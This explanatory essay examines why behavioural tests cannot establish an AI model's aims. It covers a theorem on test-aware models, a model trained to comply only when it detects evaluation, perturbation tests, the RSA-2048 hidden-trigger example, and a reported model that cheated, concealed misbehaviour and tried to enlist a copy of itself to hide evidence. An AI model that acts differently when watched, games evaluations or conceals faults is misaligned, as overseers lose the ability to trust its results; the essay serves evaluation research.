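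Nobody could build Block's lookup machine. Even with only ten sensible remarks at each of 100 turns, it would have to store 10^100 conversations, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't refute Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be possible in principle. But it means that a real system that handles a wide range of new conversations must produce its answers in a way that needs less storage than looking them up. Success on varied, newly written tests is therefore better evidence of ability than success on a fixed test.

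Aims are harder to infer than ability. Block's machine matches a thinking person in every possible hour-long conversation, but a model with bad aims only has to match a well-behaved model on the test inputs.

#### The non-identifiability result

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, illustrates the problem with an agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails line the safe bridge. In real use, the guardrails are there only half the time. Three different agents might pass every test:

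- The robust agent avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails.
- The dependent agent needs the guardrails to find its way and fails without them.
- The conditional agent wants to take as few steps as possible. It follows the safe path when there are many guardrails, as in the tests, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

Santos-Grueiro proves a general version of this result. The proof concerns two possible sets of aims and makes three assumptions:

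1. The tester sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. A model can make its behaviour depend on a signal that is related to whether it is in a test.
3. The two sets of aims lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation but to different behaviour in some others.

The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the model's responses. These assumptions make each response as likely under one set of aims as under the other, so the same is true of each transcript the tester could see. Any rule for judging the transcripts will therefore pass models with either set of aims equally often, and repeating the test will not help tell them apart.

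The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption. If two sets of aims lead to the same behaviour throughout the test, it follows almost immediately that the test cannot distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro says that behavioural tests can still find failures and measure how well a model follows rules under the tested conditions, and does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result. The theorem is useful because it identifies what someone would have to deny to infer a model's aims from its behaviour. For example, they could argue that training is unlikely to produce a model that behaves well throughout a varied test but badly elsewhere. This may be reasonable, but the test scores do not establish it.

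Santos-Grueiro also trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as an example. The model complied perfectly when the prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation, but less reliably when the sign was implicit. This shows that ordinary training can make compliance depend on signs of a test. Because Santos-Grueiro trained the model to behave this way, the result is not evidence that models develop hidden aims by themselves.

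#### How much behaviour can differ

A model cannot behave differently in tests and real use unless it receives some information about which is which. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a limit. If half the inputs are tests, the difference V between the model's behaviour in tests and in real use satisfies

V ≤ √(2I)

where I is the amount of information that the model's inputs carry about whether it is in a test, in units called nats. V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any type of response.

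Suppose all the available clues would let a model guess correctly whether it is being tested only 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005 and V is at most 0.1, so a model that never misbehaved in tests could misbehave in at most 10% of real uses. If the clues allowed 99% accuracy, the formula would give a limit above 1, which would not rule out any rate of misbehaviour.

This is a theoretical reason to make tests resemble real use, but it is hard to apply. A tester can measure how well a particular model guesses, but the formula depends on all the information in the inputs, including clues nobody has noticed. A limit of 10% would also be far too high for serious harm.

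#### Perturbation tests

A tester who suspects that the agents in the lava example rely on the guardrails can remove the guardrails and run the test again. The robust agent will still pass, while the other two will fail. To tell those two apart, the tester could leave the guardrails out and make the safe path the shortest. The conditional agent would then have no reason to take a risk, but the dependent agent would still get lost.

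Cherep and colleagues argue that AI evaluation needs more experiments of this kind, called perturbation tests. Their aim is to distinguish agents that get the same usual score but differ in a property the tester cares about, such as strategy. This requires another measurement that differs whenever that property does.

One example is a shopping assistant whose score depends on whether customers buy what it recommends. Two agents could make the same number of sales, one by working out what each customer wants and the other by always recommending highly rated products. A tester can distinguish them by changing only the ratings. If the recommendations follow the ratings regardless of the customer's preferences, the agent is probably relying on the ratings.

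A customer service agent can earn good reviews by listening to complaints or by immediately refunding everyone. The tester can vary how complicated the complaints are, and an agent that responds the same way every time is probably following a simple script.

Cherep and colleagues ran such experiments on shopping websites. Their software intercepts a web page before it reaches the agent and changes details such as prices, ratings and the user's profile. They report that leading agents were much more sensitive than human shoppers to every factor they varied. Because they controlled the changes, they could attribute differences in the agents' choices to particular factors, which they could not have done by counting successful purchases.

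Perturbation tests rule out particular explanations of good behaviour. Santos-Grueiro's theorem still applies to them, because each changed situation only adds to a finite set of tested situations. The tests also depend on the tester thinking of the right thing to change. A tester who varied the lava, the size of the grid and the starting point but kept the guardrails would learn nothing about what happens without guardrails.

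Some triggers are impossible for any tester to produce. Hubinger repeats an example from Paul Christiano about RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody knows how to find the primes in a reasonable time, but anyone who had them could check them by multiplying. A model could behave well until it saw the correct primes, which no tester could show it. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a model's bad behaviour could depend on evidence that a tester cannot fake.

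Training a model to do something can help reveal hidden abilities, but it does not solve this problem because it also changes what the model tends to do. A tester who trains a model to hack can learn how well it hacks, but not whether the original model would have chosen to. Hubinger therefore thinks that evaluations involving training are useful mainly for measuring capabilities. A tester who uses a behavioural test of aims without such training can trust it only if they already have some other reason to believe that the model is not gaming it.

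#### When less misbehaviour is not reassuring

A fall in detected misbehaviour can mean that a model has improved or that it has become better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR discusses this in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which openly cheated and sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR found this behaviour reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch these faults, it would probably also catch more dangerous ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

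METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR argues that traditional testing before release cannot establish whether models are behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour, and that evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

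Openly bad behaviour is evidence of a fault, and a clean result is more reassuring if the same monitoring has caught faults that testers planted. But a lower rate of detected misbehaviour is ambiguous unless the tester knows how reliably the monitoring detects it.

#### What internal methods can add

Researchers could in principle look inside a model to distinguish between aims that lead to the same behaviour in tests. In the lava example, they might find that the conditional agent calculates the density of the guardrails and uses it to choose a path. They would then know about the danger without having to test the agent on a layout without guardrails.

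Current methods are far from doing this reliably for large models. In the auditing game, probes gave false alarms even though the researchers knew what kind of fault they were looking for. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods of studying internals are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Santos-Grueiro notes that nobody has established how to distinguish an internal feature that reflects robustly good aims from one that works only under particular conditions.

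Behavioural and internal methods can still help each other. Cherep and colleagues suggest using behavioural tests to find a pattern, then studying the model's internals to learn what produces it. Internal methods can provide strong evidence about causes within a model, but that evidence is hard to turn into a general description of how the model will behave in other settings. Researchers can check such a description with further behavioural tests.

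Hubinger concluded in 2023 that trustworthy evaluations of a model's aims would probably have to measure how well researchers understand the model. He identified an assumption that would make each of the other types of evaluation he considered trustworthy, but wrote only question marks for evaluations of understanding, because nobody knew how to measure it reliably.
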